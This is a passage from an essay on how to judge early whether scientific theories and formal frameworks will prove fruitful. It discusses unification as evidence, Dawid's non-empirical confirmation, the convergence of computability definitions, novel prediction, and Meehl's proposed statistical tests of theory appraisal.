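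The smaller s is, the greater the surprise. Castellani and colleagues apply this to particle physics. In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow noticed that the known particles fit a larger pattern of symmetry, as they would if the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces were aspects of a single force. Later estimates put the chance of such a fit at about 3.2%, so s = 0.032. With t = 0.03, the formula gives 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.032) = 0.49. If the particles had been certain to fit whether or not the forces were unified, the probability would have stayed at 0.03.

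That is a large rise, but it applies to grand unification in general. The discovery soon led physicists to other patterns that fitted equally well, so each one deserves less credit. Experiments have since ruled out the simplest version, which predicts proton decay too fast to fit the data, and no version has been confirmed.

Unification counts for little where s is close to 1. Conspiracy theorists point to how many odd facts their theory explains, but their methods are so flexible that they could produce a unified story for almost any set of facts. Castellani and colleagues also give an example from serious scholarship. Scholars have explained the spread of the Indo-European languages by the expansion of farming from Anatolia or by the rise of horse riding on the Eurasian steppe. Each account tied the languages to one other great migration of culture, and recent genetic studies have made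 both doubtful. The evidence was so loose that a diligent scholar could expect to find some unified account, and the existence of two rival accounts should perhaps have been a warning. Catastrophe theory's breadth in the social sciences was easy to achieve for much the same reason.

### Trusting a theory before the tests

Richard Dawid, one of the three philosophers behind the surprise argument, had earlier defended a broader claim. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (Dawid, 2017), he sets out three arguments that physicists use to trust a theory they cannot yet test:

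- No alternatives: scientists have searched hard for another theory that solves the same problem and have not found one.
- Past success: similar theories in the same field have usually turned out well when somebody tested them.
- Unexpected explanatory interconnections: a theory that physicists developed for one problem turns out to solve others.

Dawid thinks all three support the same conclusion, that very few theories could fit the evidence. If there were many possible theories and few problems, a theory built for one problem would have no particular reason to solve another, but if there are few theories and many problems, each theory has to solve several. The fewer the possible theories, the more likely the one in hand is to be viable, by which he means that it would agree with all the data anyone could collect in its domain.

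He accepts that each argument is weak alone. For instance, scientists may have found no alternatives because they were not clever enough, and a theory may solve several problems because the problems share a deeper connection unrelated to the theory. But the arguments can make up for one another's weaknesses. If theories without known rivals have usually passed their tests, a lack of cleverness is a poor explanation for the lack of rivals.

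The disputed case is string theory, which replaces point particles with tiny vibrating strings and aims to unify gravity with the other forces. Many specialists trust it, though nobody has tested it directly. The physicist Carlo Rovelli, who helped develop the rival theory of loop quantum gravity, objects in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016). He agrees that scientists have always used arguments like Dawid's. Einstein, for example, trusted general relativity before anyone had observed the sun bending light. But Rovelli calls this preliminary appraisal, and he argues that only observation can validate a theory, making it reliable enough for people to stake their lives on it.

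Rovelli also attacks the premises. Supporters of string theory and supporters of loop quantum gravity each call their own theory the only game in town, because they start from different assumptions. String theorists also expected much that did not happen, such as a calculation of the constants of particle physics from first principles and the discovery of new supersymmetric particles at CERN's collider. Each disappointment should have lowered their confidence, yet the string theorist Joseph Polchinski put the probability that the theory is correct at 98.5%.

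Dawid answers that philosophers use "confirmation" for any rise in probability, and that no theory has ever been conclusively confirmed without data. He still thinks intermediate degrees of trust matter when a decisive test may be more than a generation away. As a success, he cites the Higgs mechanism, which nearly all particle physicists trusted before experimenters found the Higgs boson in 2012. His answer addresses the dispute over the word "confirmation" but not the failed expectations, which everyone would count as ordinary evidence against string theory.

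The philosopher Cristin Chall criticizes all three arguments, especially as applied to string theory. Chall thinks the argument from past success adds no support, because any successor to today's particle physics has to reproduce the predictions of the theory it replaces and so already gets credit for them through ordinary testing. Dawid presented the arguments' dependence on one another as a strength, but Chall says it means that the failure of one casts doubt on the rest. If Chall is right about past success, the loss is serious, because only that argument connects the other two to experiment.

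Another quantum gravity theorist, Daniele Oriti, argues in *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) that scientists cannot do without this kind of assessment but that it ranks below testing. He urges them to develop as many rival theories as they can, especially when experiments are scarce. This advice matters for the argument from no alternatives, because that argument is no stronger than the search for alternatives behind it.

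### Sakurai's ten answers

Unexpected connections can be valuable even when the theory that makes them is wrong. In 1960, Jun Jon Sakurai proposed a theory of the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together, by copying the structure of the quantum theory of electricity. He could not calculate precise predictions because the mathematics of the day gave infinities for everything beyond rough estimates. Ruiz de Olano, in *Confirmation, or Pursuit-Worthiness?*, describes how Sakurai instead defended the theory by showing that it cleared up puzzles it had not been designed for.

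One puzzle was about how pions bounce off protons and neutrons. Physicists classify each pairing by a number called total isospin. Experiments showed that in slow, head-on encounters the two particles attract if this number is 1/2 and repel if it is 3/2. In Sakurai's theory, the force between them is proportional to a product of their isospins, which is −1 in the first case and +1/2 in the second, so the theory predicts the change from attraction to repulsion. Sakurai wrote that if ten such yes-or-no predictions of a theory are correct, the probability of getting them all right by luck is 1 in 1,024.

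That figure is too favourable to the theory. It holds only if each answer was a fair coin toss, the ten were independent, and Sakurai did not choose puzzles that suited him. It also compares the theory only with luck, and a different theory with some of the same features might have done as well.

Sakurai himself also pointed out a flaw in the theory. Its symmetry required the force-carrying particles to be massless, but his explanations of the puzzles required them to have mass. He wrote that the theory might turn out to be wrong but was worth working out, and he listed twelve directions for further research. Physicists now explain the strong force differently, but the Standard Model of particle physics relies on his result that several forces of this type can coexist in one theory without disturbing each other's strengths.

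Ruiz de Olano uses Sakurai's example to argue against Dawid, who holds that good reasons for working on a theory are ultimately reasons for thinking it viable. Sakurai knew that his theory could not be viable as it stood, but he was still right to recommend it, because an incorrect theory can lead to a correct one. The unexpected connections are therefore a better guide to which theories to pursue than to which to accept.

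### From physical theories to formal frameworks

We can't ask whether a framework such as the theory of vector spaces agrees with all possible data. Dawid doubts that the new mathematics a physical theory inspires is evidence for the theory. He notes that nineteenth-century mathematicians got plenty of good mathematics from spaces with many dimensions precisely because they had left realistic physics behind. But someone judging a framework is looking for good mathematics, so they only need to know whether early unification makes more of it likely.

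The formula for surprise still works if we give its terms new meanings. Let t be the share of new frameworks that prove fruitful, and s the share of unfruitful ones that still produce a link as impressive as the one observed. Suppose that every fruitful framework produces such a link and that t is 5%. If s is 50%, finding the link raises the chance that the framework is fruitful from 5% to about 10%. If s is 5%, the chance rises to about 51%. These figures are invented, but they show how much the result depends on how often unfruitful frameworks produce equally impressive links.

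A further difficulty is that a perfect reasoner would give every theorem a probability of 1, so no theorem could be informative about another. Mathematical results can surprise only people who have not yet seen the proof. Their surprise counts only if it is well founded, since anyone can be surprised by a connection between two subjects they know little about. So the people to ask are those who know both fields well.

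Evaluators should first check that the link is more than a change of notation. Suppose somebody renames points "agents" and straight lines "agreements". The theorem that exactly one line passes through any two points becomes the theorem that any two agents share exactly one agreement. This teaches us nothing about real agreements, because nobody has shown that they obey the axioms, and it makes no problem in geometry easier. Geometry appears to cover politics only because every theorem can be translated in this way. Good notation can save a lot of work, but familiar results can always be translated into new notation, so the translation is not surprising.

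The link between geometry and algebra that René Descartes published in 1637 later helped settle an ancient problem. Ancient geometers had tried and failed to construct, with ruler and compass, the side of a cube with twice the volume of a given cube. Each step with these tools solves an equation of degree one or two. Any length they can produce therefore comes from repeated square roots, and the simplest equation for it has degree 1, 2, 4, 8 or a higher power of two. If the original cube has sides of length 1, the new side x satisfies x³ = 2 and no equation of lower degree, so the construction is impossible. Pierre Wantzel published a proof in 1837.

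Wantzel used this link to answer, with a result about equations, a question that geometers had been unable to settle. He did so two hundred years after Descartes, too late to help an early evaluator, but Descartes had already used his method on a general problem about curves that ancient geometers had left unfinished. An evaluator can therefore ask what question in one field a new link has already answered with a result from another.

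By this standard, Nash equilibrium's agreement with the minimax theorem was a modest sign of fruitfulness. The discovery that turbo decoding is a case of belief propagation was a strong sign, but it came late.

### Three definitions of computability

In 1936, an unexpected unification gave a strong and almost immediate sign of fruitfulness. David Hilbert had asked for a mechanical procedure to decide whether any given statement of logic is provable. Proving that no such procedure exists requires an exact definition of "mechanical procedure", and several people defined it in very different ways.

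Alonzo Church, at Princeton, used the lambda calculus, a notation for functions in which all calculation consists of substituting one expression into another. Kurt Gödel, developing a suggestion by Jacques Herbrand, defined the general recursive functions, whose values follow step by step from a list of equations. In Cambridge, Alan Turing imagined a machine that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of instructions. The three definitions treat even 2 + 3 differently:

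- In the lambda calculus, the number 2 is the operation of doing something twice. To add 3 and 2 is to do the thing three times and then twice more.
- Gödel's method uses the equations x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. Applying the second three times and then the first reduces 2 + 3 to 2 + 1 + 1 + 1.
- Turing's machine could start with two strokes, a blank and three strokes. It fills the blank with a stroke, which makes six, and then erases the last one.

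Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that the lambda calculus and the recursive functions cover exactly the same calculations. In his 1936 paper, Church cited the agreement of two such different definitions as a reason to believe that they had captured the informal idea of calculation. Turing, unaware of Church's results, submitted his paper in May 1936. In August he added an appendix sketching a proof that his machines compute exactly what the lambda calculus does. That October, Emil Post submitted a definition very similar to Turing's, which he had reached independently. Church reviewed Turing's paper in 1937 and said that Turing's definition had the advantage of making the match with the ordinary idea immediately evident. The leading people in the subject therefore recognised the convergence within about a year.

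The agreement was surprising because nothing about substitution, equations or a tape suggests that they should have the same limits. Church and Turing had each proved that Hilbert's procedure does not exist, and because the definitions agreed, an impossibility proof for one held for all. In 1947 Post and Andrey Markov independently used such results to prove that no general method can solve an algebra problem Axel Thue had posed in 1914.

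Convergence is weaker evidence when researchers talk to each other or share assumptions, since they can all make the same mistake. Church, Kleene and Gödel were all in Princeton in 1934, which made Turing's independent arrival especially valuable. Gödel had told Church that year that it was "thoroughly unsatisfactory" to define calculability by the lambda calculus, and the proof that it agreed with his own definition did not change his mind. He was persuaded by Turing's analysis of how a human clerk calculates, with a limited number of symbols in view and a limited number of states of mind. Agreement between definitions was therefore not enough for Gödel, one of the best judges at the time, without an argument that one of them fitted the original idea.

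The convergence also did not indicate how useful the framework would be in practice. It showed which problems a machine could solve given unlimited time, but not which it could solve in a reasonable time. Researchers built the theory of how long problems take to solve largely in the 1960s.

Such convergence is possible only if several people are trying to define the same thing. Hilbert had made his question famous, so there were rival definitions to compare. Most new frameworks have no rivals in their first few years, so a lack of convergence in that period means very little. Nash's definition, for example, had no independent counterpart in 1951.

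## Are novel predictions and solved problems early signs of fruitfulness?

A new framework with no rivals to converge with can still have a correct consequence that nobody built into it, or somebody may use it to solve a problem. Philosophers have argued since the 1840s about how much such successes should count. They mostly had empirical theories in mind, so their arguments need some adapting for a framework that makes no claims about the physical world.

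### Progressive and degenerating programmes

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics and science, thought we should judge a series of theories rather than a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) sets out his account. A research programme has a hard core, which its supporters always keep, and a protective belt of other assumptions, which they adjust when observations disagree. In Newton's programme, the laws of motion and gravity were the hard core. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept the laws and assumed that another planet was pulling on it. They calculated that planet's position, and in 1846 observers found Neptune very near it.

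Lakatos called a programme theoretically progressive if each adjustment predicts some unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if observations confirm such predictions. A programme degenerates when its supporters only adjust it to fit facts that others have already discovered. This criterion helps little early on, because it applies only to a series of adjustments and a degenerating programme can recover. Lakatos himself thought his methodology gave working scientists almost no guidance, though Nolan (1999), in *Is Fertility Virtuous In Its Own Right?*, thinks this goes too far.

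The reason to prefer predictions is that a theorist who already knows a fact can shape the theory to fit it. Lakatos therefore asked for facts that nobody knew when the theory appeared. But it seems odd for the strength of the evidence to depend on when a fact was discovered. Later philosophers, including John Worrall, asked only whether the theorist used the fact to build the theory. General relativity, for example, explains a slow drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades before. Elie Zahar counted this as a novel success because, he argued, Einstein had not built the theory around it.

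Patrick Maher's coin example shows how a successful prediction can add to our confidence in the next one. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results and guesses that the next will be heads. Another calls all 100 tosses in advance and gets the first 99 right. Both say that the next toss will be heads, but we would bet only on the second person, who evidently has some method of predicting the tosses.

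A fact used in building a theory can still support it. Colin Howson gives the example of an urn of black and white tickets. If 620 of 1,000 draws are black, we can propose that about 62% of the tickets are black. The draws support this proposal very well even though we built it from them, because we already knew how the urn works and had only one number to set. Fitting a theory to known facts is suspicious when the theorist had so much freedom that almost any data would have fitted, as in many social applications of catastrophe theory.

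Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, argues that the theorist's biography is irrelevant. On this view, a result's support for a theory depends on whether it follows from the theory or somebody had to add it by hand. This criterion suits formal frameworks because an evaluator can check it on paper. Syrjänen also warns that when many people compete to produce theories, a few will have striking successes by luck. If each of 1,000 worthless proposals has a 1% chance of a striking success, we should expect ten such successes.

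### What convinced the scientists

In *Dynamics of Theory Change*, the historian of science Stephen Brush (1995) asked whether scientists give novel predictions extra weight. He argued that philosophers had treated this mostly as a question of logic and that historians had rarely studied it. One of his cases was the bending of starlight by the sun, which Einstein predicted and astronomers confirmed in 1919. The result impressed the public, but Brush found that physicists gave it no more weight than the already known drift in Mercury's orbit. He reached similar conclusions about big bang cosmology and theories of the thin, electrically charged gas in space.

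The one exception he found was the periodic table. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev described three undiscovered elements in detail, and chemists found them as gallium in 1875, scandium in 1879 and germanium in 1886. On the popular account, chemists were lukewarm about the table until these discoveries. Scerri and Worrall (2001), in *Prediction and the Periodic Table*, dispute even this case. They point out that Mendeleev's 1869 tables already had question marks at atomic weights 45, 68 and 70, close to the true values of 44.6, 69.2 and 72, and that a German translation appeared at once. The Royal Society gave Mendeleev its Davy Medal in 1882, but jointly with Lothar Meyer, and the citation did not mention the predictions. Scerri and Worrall think that finding a place for argon, a gas for which the table had no slot, counted for as much as the predictions did.

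Samuel Schindler disagrees. He thinks the predictions did help to win chemists over, by showing that ordering the elements by atomic weight made the facts cohere. Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz summarise his reply in *Introduction Novel Predictions*.

Brush's finding concerns predictions made before the observations. It is not evidence against giving extra weight to facts that a theory explains without having been designed to fit them, even if those facts were already known. Brush also studied why scientists accepted theories, and a striking prediction may do more to persuade them to work on a theory than to accept it.

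Mendeleev's case also shows the danger of remembering only successful predictions. *Where Mendeleev was wrong* (Lente, 2019) lists the elements he predicted that nobody ever found, including two lighter than hydrogen. Most of the mistakes arose because he could not place the rare earth metals correctly.

### Amending a theory that meets trouble

The philosopher of science Ernan McMullin valued a different kind of success. He considered a theory fertile if, when it fails, the theory itself suggests a natural way to amend it. For instance, physicists who begin with a simplified model know from the start which simplifications they may have to drop. McMullin distinguished a theory's proven fertility, its record of such amendments, from its untested promise.

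McMullin's favourite example was Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, which Arnold Sommerfeld extended. In the model, an atom emits light of a fixed wavelength when an electron drops from one fixed orbit to another. Schindler (2017), in *Theoretical fertility McMullin-style*, examines each amendment to the model and finds that none fits McMullin's account.

The earliest amendment dealt with some lines in the spectrum of a mixture of hydrogen and helium that Bohr's model did not allow for hydrogen. Bohr attributed them to helium atoms with a single electron. A helium nucleus has twice the charge of a hydrogen nucleus, so the constant in his formula should have been exactly 4 times as large for helium. The measured ratio was 4.0016. Bohr had treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy, and when he allowed it to move slightly, the predicted ratio became 4.00163. Schindler objects that applying a model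 to another element does not remove a simplification. I agree, but letting the nucleus move does remove one, and I think it is a fair example of what McMullin meant.

The next amendment had to explain why some hydrogen lines are really close pairs. Sommerfeld allowed the electron to follow ellipses as well as circles, with a shape that depends on two whole numbers, n and n′:

1 − ε² = n² / (n + n′)²

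The eccentricity ε is 0 for a circle and close to 1 for a long, thin ellipse. If n + n′ = 2, the electron can follow a circle (n = 2, n′ = 0) or an ellipse with ε = 0.87 (n = 1, n′ = 1). Without relativity, the two orbits would have the same energy. Relativity makes their energies slightly different because the electron on the ellipse speeds up near the nucleus. The spectral line therefore splits in two, and Sommerfeld calculated the spacing correctly.

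McMullin thought that ellipses were bound to come, since they are the normal paths under this kind of force. Schindler replies that Sommerfeld introduced them to fit the paired spectral lines, kept the circles, and even thought circles the likeliest orbits. The point about circles seems weak, because Sommerfeld could drop the assumption that every orbit is circular and still allow some circular ones. Schindler's evidence about the reception is stronger. Einstein told Sommerfeld in February 1916 that the work was a revelation, months before anyone had confirmed its new prediction for helium, so the confirmation of a novel prediction cannot explain Einstein's enthusiasm.

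George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit proposed electron spin in 1925, mainly to explain how magnetic fields split certain spectral lines. McMullin admitted that nothing in Bohr's original model had suggested spin, but physicists still welcomed the proposal. Schindler concludes that some theories allow natural amendments, but nobody has yet explained what makes an amendment natural.

Schindler contrasts this with the theory that heat in a gas is the motion of its molecules. The theory gives the ratio of two specific heats as (2 + n)/n, where n is the number of independent ways in which a molecule can store energy. Oxygen and nitrogen molecules can travel in three directions, rotate in two ways and vibrate, which makes n = 6 and the ratio 1.33, but experiments gave about 1.4. In 1876 Ludwig Boltzmann left out the vibration, which makes n = 5 and the ratio exactly 1.4. James Clerk Maxwell objected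 that the light from gases showed that their molecules do vibrate. Quantum mechanics later showed that Boltzmann was right to leave the vibration out, because it hardly affects the ratio except at high temperatures.

Physicists welcomed the amendments to Bohr's atom but abandoned its orbits within a decade or so. They resisted a correct amendment to the theory of gases, which later became part of statistical mechanics, one of the most fruitful frameworks in physics. Whether an amendment seems natural is therefore a poor guide to fruitfulness in physics, at least when experts judge it at the time.

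It may work better for formal frameworks, where people can see exactly what an amendment requires. Pathfinder's builders could drop the assumption that symptoms are independent by adding arrows, whereas a programmer using certainty factors had to write exceptions by hand. Anyone comparing the two methods could have seen this difference within five years.

### Is fertility a separate virtue?

Nolan argues that fertility is not a virtue in its own right. A theory's promise is valuable because it may lead to other virtues, such as wider scope, better predictions and more unification. The value of a past record of successful amendments is harder to explain, because those gains have already been made. Nolan answers that the record supports the general idea behind the theory. The idea came before the amendments, so their success is a novel prediction of the idea, even if each amended theory only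 fits known facts.

*The Fertility of Theories* (Segall 2009) illustrates this with the gas laws. The simplest law, PV = RT, relates pressure P, volume V and temperature T through a constant R, and treats molecules as points that do not interact. Allowing for their size gives P(V − b) = RT, and allowing for their attraction as well gives (P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT, where a and b are constants. Each step supported the idea that gases consist of molecules.

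But Segall thinks the gas laws are an unusually tidy case and that the hardening of metal is more typical. Metal becomes harder to shape as a blacksmith hammers it. In 1934 Geoffrey Taylor explained this by dislocations, line-shaped flaws in a crystal that allow it to deform by moving, and that obstruct one another as they multiply. Taylor did not say how they multiply, and Charles Frank and Thornton Read supplied a mechanism in 1950. Electron microscopes later revealed arrangements of dislocations that nobody had predicted and that explained a further stage of hardening. These advances came from the details of the latest theory and from surprises in the laboratory, and were not predicted by the general idea that metals deform through dislocations.

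Nolan could reply that the general idea need not predict each step, only that the approach will keep working. Schindler objects that such ideas are so vague that almost any evidence fits them, and *Theoretical Fertility without Novel Success* (Schindler 2018) still denies that this kind of fertility reduces to novel prediction. But a vague prediction can support an idea if a bad idea would probably fail it. If sound ideas survive nine in ten of the difficulties they meet and unsound ones survive half, then surviving three difficulties raises the chance that an idea is sound from 10% to about 39%.

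If Nolan is right, evaluators can test a claim that a framework is promising by asking which problems it is likely to solve or which subjects it is likely to connect, and why, without looking for a separate quality called fertility. A new framework has no record, so they have only its promise to go on. Nolan leaves open how to detect promise, but insists that people can do it with some accuracy, since researchers have to choose what to work on. Segall's account is less encouraging, because if the next steps depend on details and surprises, evaluators can't predict much about how far a framework will go from the general idea behind it.

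### Successes without observations

A formal framework makes no predictions that an observation could confirm, but it can still have successes that its author did not build in.

One early sign of fruitfulness is that a framework recovers known results. This can happen in the first paper or take years, as when Pearl's algorithm turned out to include the turbo decoder as a special case. Recovery is impressive only if the author could not have arranged it. Readers rarely learn how many definitions an author tried before finding some that gave the familiar answer, but they can check whether the result needs an assumption that the framework uses for nothing else. If it does, the author probably added the assumption to get the result.

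Settling an old open problem is harder to arrange. Nineteenth-century algebraists studied invariants, expressions that keep their value under certain changes of variables, as b² − 4ac does for ax² + bxy + cy². In 1868 Paul Gordan proved that for two variables, a finite list of invariants generates all the rest. Algebraists spent the next twenty years trying to extend his proof to more variables by long calculations. In 1888 David Hilbert proved the result for any number of variables by reasoning about whole systems of polynomials at once, and his method became one of the foundations of modern algebra.

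An evaluator in 1890 would have been right to take notice, but such successes can come very late, as Wantzel's did, and a solution may depend more on the solver's skill than on the framework. The best check is whether somebody else can solve a second problem the same way, which relates to Haufe's families of problems.

A framework may also turn a vague question into one that people can answer. This kind of success comes earliest, often with the definitions themselves, and is the most likely to mislead, because the exact question may not be the one people cared about. Shannon asked the question engineers cared about, and real codes later came close to his limit, but psychologists learned much less about the mind from equally exact questions posed in bits.

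### The Legendre symbol

Tappenden looked at fruitfulness on a smaller scale, in single definitions. The philosopher Jamie Tappenden wrote two chapters on the subject for Paolo Mancosu's collection *The Philosophy of Mathematical Practice* (2008). Mathematicians often call one definition natural and another artificial, and Tappenden argues that this is more than taste, because further research can show that they were right or wrong. One of the examples is the Legendre symbol. For an odd prime p and a whole number n, textbooks define it case by case:

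- (n/p) = 1 if p does not divide n and some square leaves the same remainder as n when divided by p.
- (n/p) = −1 if no square does.
- (n/p) = 0 if p divides n.

For p = 7, the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 leave the remainders 1, 4, 2, 2, 4 and 1. The symbol is therefore 1 for the numbers 1, 2 and 4, and −1 for 3, 5 and 6.

The value of a product is the product of the values, (mn/p) = (m/p)(n/p), so the three labels are not as arbitrary as they look. For example, when p = 7, 3 and 5 both have the value −1, and their product, 15, leaves remainder 1 and has the value 1. The symbol also makes the law of quadratic reciprocity compact to state. For distinct odd primes p and q, (p/q) and (q/p) are equal unless both primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, in which case they have opposite signs.

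Suppose we want to know whether any square leaves remainder 15 when divided by 101. Multiplication splits the question into (3/101) and (5/101). Since 101 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, we can turn both symbols upside down. Dividing 101 by 3 leaves 2, which is not the remainder of any square, so (3/101) = −1. Dividing 101 by 5 leaves 1, which is, so (5/101) = 1. The product is −1 and the answer is no, without searching through any squares. (The same working shows that some square leaves remainder 5, and indeed 45² = 2,025 = 20 × 101 + 5.)

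Later work showed how well chosen the symbol was. In 1837 Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet used a family of functions that includes it to prove, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7. By 1927 Hilbert and Emil Artin had found much more general laws that include quadratic reciprocity as a special case.

Little of this was visible when Adrien-Marie Legendre introduced the symbol in 1798 as an abbreviation for the remainder of a certain power, which makes the multiplication rule immediate. He and Leonhard Euler had already stated the reciprocity law without it, and Carl Friedrich Gauss published the first complete proof in 1801, also without it. A reader at the time could reasonably have called the symbol a convenient shorthand. The multiplication rule was a clue that it might be more, but many functions obey such a rule and most never become important.

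Tappenden's discussion of prime numbers suggests a way to get evidence sooner. Besides the usual definition of a prime, there is a second one: a number above 1 that cannot divide a product without dividing one of the factors. Among the whole numbers, both definitions pick out exactly the same primes, so no example there can favour either. But they come apart among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers. There

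6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5)

and 2 cannot be broken into smaller factors, yet it divides the second product without dividing either factor. Mathematicians adopted the second definition for such systems because the theory of factorisation works better with it. They came to these numbers in the nineteenth century, through other problems. An evaluator who has to choose between two definitions can try both in a neighbouring system straight away.

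## Have early signs been tested against long-run success?

Nobody seems to have tested early signs on a fair sample of past frameworks that includes failures. In *Cliometric Metatheory* (1992), the psychologist Paul Meehl explained how to run such a test on scientific theories. He thought that better ways of judging theories would be worth as much money as mapping the human genome. Researchers have since tallied the qualities scientists mention in print and measured how often papers go unnoticed for decades, but they have not counted how often the features that impress us in successful frameworks also appear in failed ones.

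### Examples for almost any rule

In the 1980s Arthur Donovan, Larry Laudan and Rachel Laudan complained that philosophers who based their accounts of scientific change on history had hardly checked them against it. With several colleagues, they split these accounts into separate claims, which contributors compared with particular episodes in the history of science. The case studies appeared in 1988 as *Scrutinizing Science*.

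One of the project's claims was that scientists often refuse to change their guiding assumptions. In a study of the vortex theory of motion, the contributor Brian Baigrie worried that such dogmatism was hard to reconcile with science being rational. Meehl answered that there is no conflict if some scientists are sometimes dogmatic, and that we would need to know how many and how often. Faust and Meehl (2002), in *Using Meta-Scientific Studies to Clarify or Resolve Questions*, point out that all fifteen of the project's claims about successor theories contain words such as "seldom", "randomly" or "always". A single case can refute a claim that something "always" happens, but it can't show whether something "seldom" happens.

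History also contains examples that fit almost any rule. If historians have 20,000 episodes to choose from, supporters of a rule that works 1% of the time can describe 200 successes. Thomas Nickles, who criticised the project in 1986, also saw the danger of relying on case studies, but Meehl found no sign that he considered statistics a remedy. The project did make vague claims definite enough to check. But its contributors did not choose their episodes at random, so we can't use their results to estimate how common anything is.

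### Scoring theories at half-life

Meehl had spent much of his career comparing clinicians' predictions about patients with those of simple formulas. In the some 175 studies he counted, the formulas almost always did at least as well as the clinicians. He thought that judging a theory was the same kind of task, because the judge has to combine several unreliable signs that often conflict. He and David Faust, another clinical psychologist, proposed using statistics to work out which signs deserve weight.

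In the test Meehl proposed, a researcher starts with a random sample of small theories from one field, such as theories of the structure of benzene or how chlorophyll works. Meehl wanted to avoid theories as large as Newton's or Darwin's, since there are few of them and thousands of small ones. A theory counts as a winner if textbooks have presented it as plain fact for about fifty years, and as a loser if they mention it only in passing, as they do phlogiston. The researcher then scores each theory on the evidence available at an early date. Meehl suggested setting that date by the theory's "experimental half-life". If scientists ran 100 experiments on a theory before they dropped it, its score depends on the first 50. A standard statistical method then finds the weights for the early signs that best separate winners from losers, and gives little weight to a sign that only repeats another.

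Meehl proposed four indexes to begin with. The most developed one measures how well a theory survives risky predictions:

C = (1 − I/S) × (1 − D/S)

Here S is the range of results that seemed possible beforehand, I is the width of the range the theory allows, and D is how far the actual result fell outside that range. Suppose a measurement could come out anywhere between 0 and 100, and the result is 55. A theory that predicted 40 to 50 gets 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. A theory that predicted 10 to 90 was correct but gets only 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. A theory's overall score is its average over all the tests. Meehl thought this matched the habits of good scientists, who are more impressed by a precise prediction that is slightly off than by a vague one that is correct.

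When a theory predicts only the shape of a curve, Meehl wanted to judge how risky the prediction was by how often that shape appears in the field's literature. He also wanted to count the kinds of experiment for which a theory makes predictions. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner and his followers, for example, predicted learning curves in detail but refused to explain a large body of work on rats in mazes. The remaining index credits a theory for links with neighbouring sciences, such as the link Watson and Crick made between the gene and chemistry.

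One objection is that some theories that survive in textbooks may turn out to be false. Meehl replied that a measure can become better than the standard used to develop it. People first judged heat by touch, yet we now trust a thermometer more than a hand. He also said he would abandon the index C if it showed almost no correlation with long-term survival in textbooks across a dozen theories from different sciences.

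He was more optimistic about sample size, calculating that 19 theories could be enough, but only if an index had a correlation of about 0.995 with the truth. He thought such a correlation "easily possible" on theoretical grounds but had no historical data to support it.

### Experts who notice the right things

Faust and Meehl illustrate the method with a study of research grants, which they did not carry out. They would list every feature that experienced reviewers consider relevant, have several people score old proposals on each feature, and calculate which scores predicted the success of the research. An applicant's past success might predict it far better than the thoroughness of the literature review.

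The best evidence that scoring early signs separately might help comes from medicine. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, specialists rated biopsy slides from patients with a terminal illness, scoring several features of each slide and judging the overall severity of the disease. The overall judgments had no relation to how long the patients lived. Some of the feature scores did, and a formula that combined these predicted survival with modest accuracy, so the specialists had noticed useful features but combined them badly in their overall judgments.

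If the same is true of frameworks, von Neumann's quick verdict on Nash equilibrium is weak evidence about whether experts can recognise early signs. An expert's separate answers to "Does it connect two fields?" and "Does it solve a problem that people already had?" may be more useful than their overall opinion of the framework.

Meehl found that his own intuition was no better. He had listed ten ways a theory can come close to the truth, from postulating the right kinds of things to getting the numbers right, and confidently predicted that people would roughly agree on which mattered most. When he asked a sample of psychologists, he found no consensus and called his prediction "utterly worthless".

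One objection to the grant study is that only funded proposals have results, so nobody can tell whether reviewers were right to reject the others. Faust and Meehl answer that many proposals rejected by one agency are funded, unchanged, by another. This answers only part of the objection, because proposals that every agency rejects have no results. Critics might also say that signs that work in biology will fail in astronomy. Faust and Meehl expect some signs to carry over better than others and think only studies of this kind can show which.

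### Adapting the design to frameworks

Meehl designed his test for theories that make predictions about the world, so it needs adapting for formal frameworks. His index C requires measurements, for instance, but another of his suggestions does not. He guessed that good theories differ from poor ones largely in how closely their concepts are connected, and proposed counting the pairs of concepts that occur together in some statement derivable from the theory. Five concepts form ten pairs, so a framework whose theorems connect seven of them scores 0.7. An evaluator could work this out within a year, and the idea is close to Carnap's remark that a fruitful concept is one we can connect with others. But trivial theorems would inflate the score, as they would Carnap's count of universal statements.

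Meehl's measure of success, fifty years in the textbooks, also needs replacing, because it shows whether scientists came to accept a theory as true. Bohr's atom failed by that standard, although physicists learned a great deal from it. For a framework, it would be better to count the old problems people solved with it, or the fields that use it.

Meehl also planned to leave out theories that were abandoned before many experiments had tested them. That makes sense for comparing theories at half-life, but someone judging month-old frameworks needs to know about the ones that were abandoned early, which may be most of them.

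An early sign can also help cause the success it predicts, by making a framework popular. The sign would then predict success even if it had nothing to do with the framework's quality. Meehl distinguished between using statistics to predict and using them to find causes, and his design works best for prediction. But a funder deciding whether to rescue a neglected framework needs to know what causes success.

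The programme remained a plan, and in 2002 Faust and Meehl still wrote that its methods "in large part, remain to be developed". The University of Minnesota's *All Publications of Paul E. Meehl* lists two sequels to the 1992 article, one from 2002 and one from 2004, after his death. Meehl or Faust is an author of each of the earliest works citing the 2002 paper in Cambridge University Press's *Crossref Citations*. Faust had lectured on the idea about a dozen times by 1991. He reported that philosophers, historians and sociologists usually misunderstood it or were hostile, but that chief executives were sympathetic because they had lost money by trusting experts over figures.

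The historian Frank Sulloway came closest to doing something similar. Faust and Meehl credit him with showing that one person, working almost alone, can build the kind of historical database they needed. But he studied which scientists accepted correct theories early, based on their age, religion and birth order rather than features of the theories.

### What scientists praise in print

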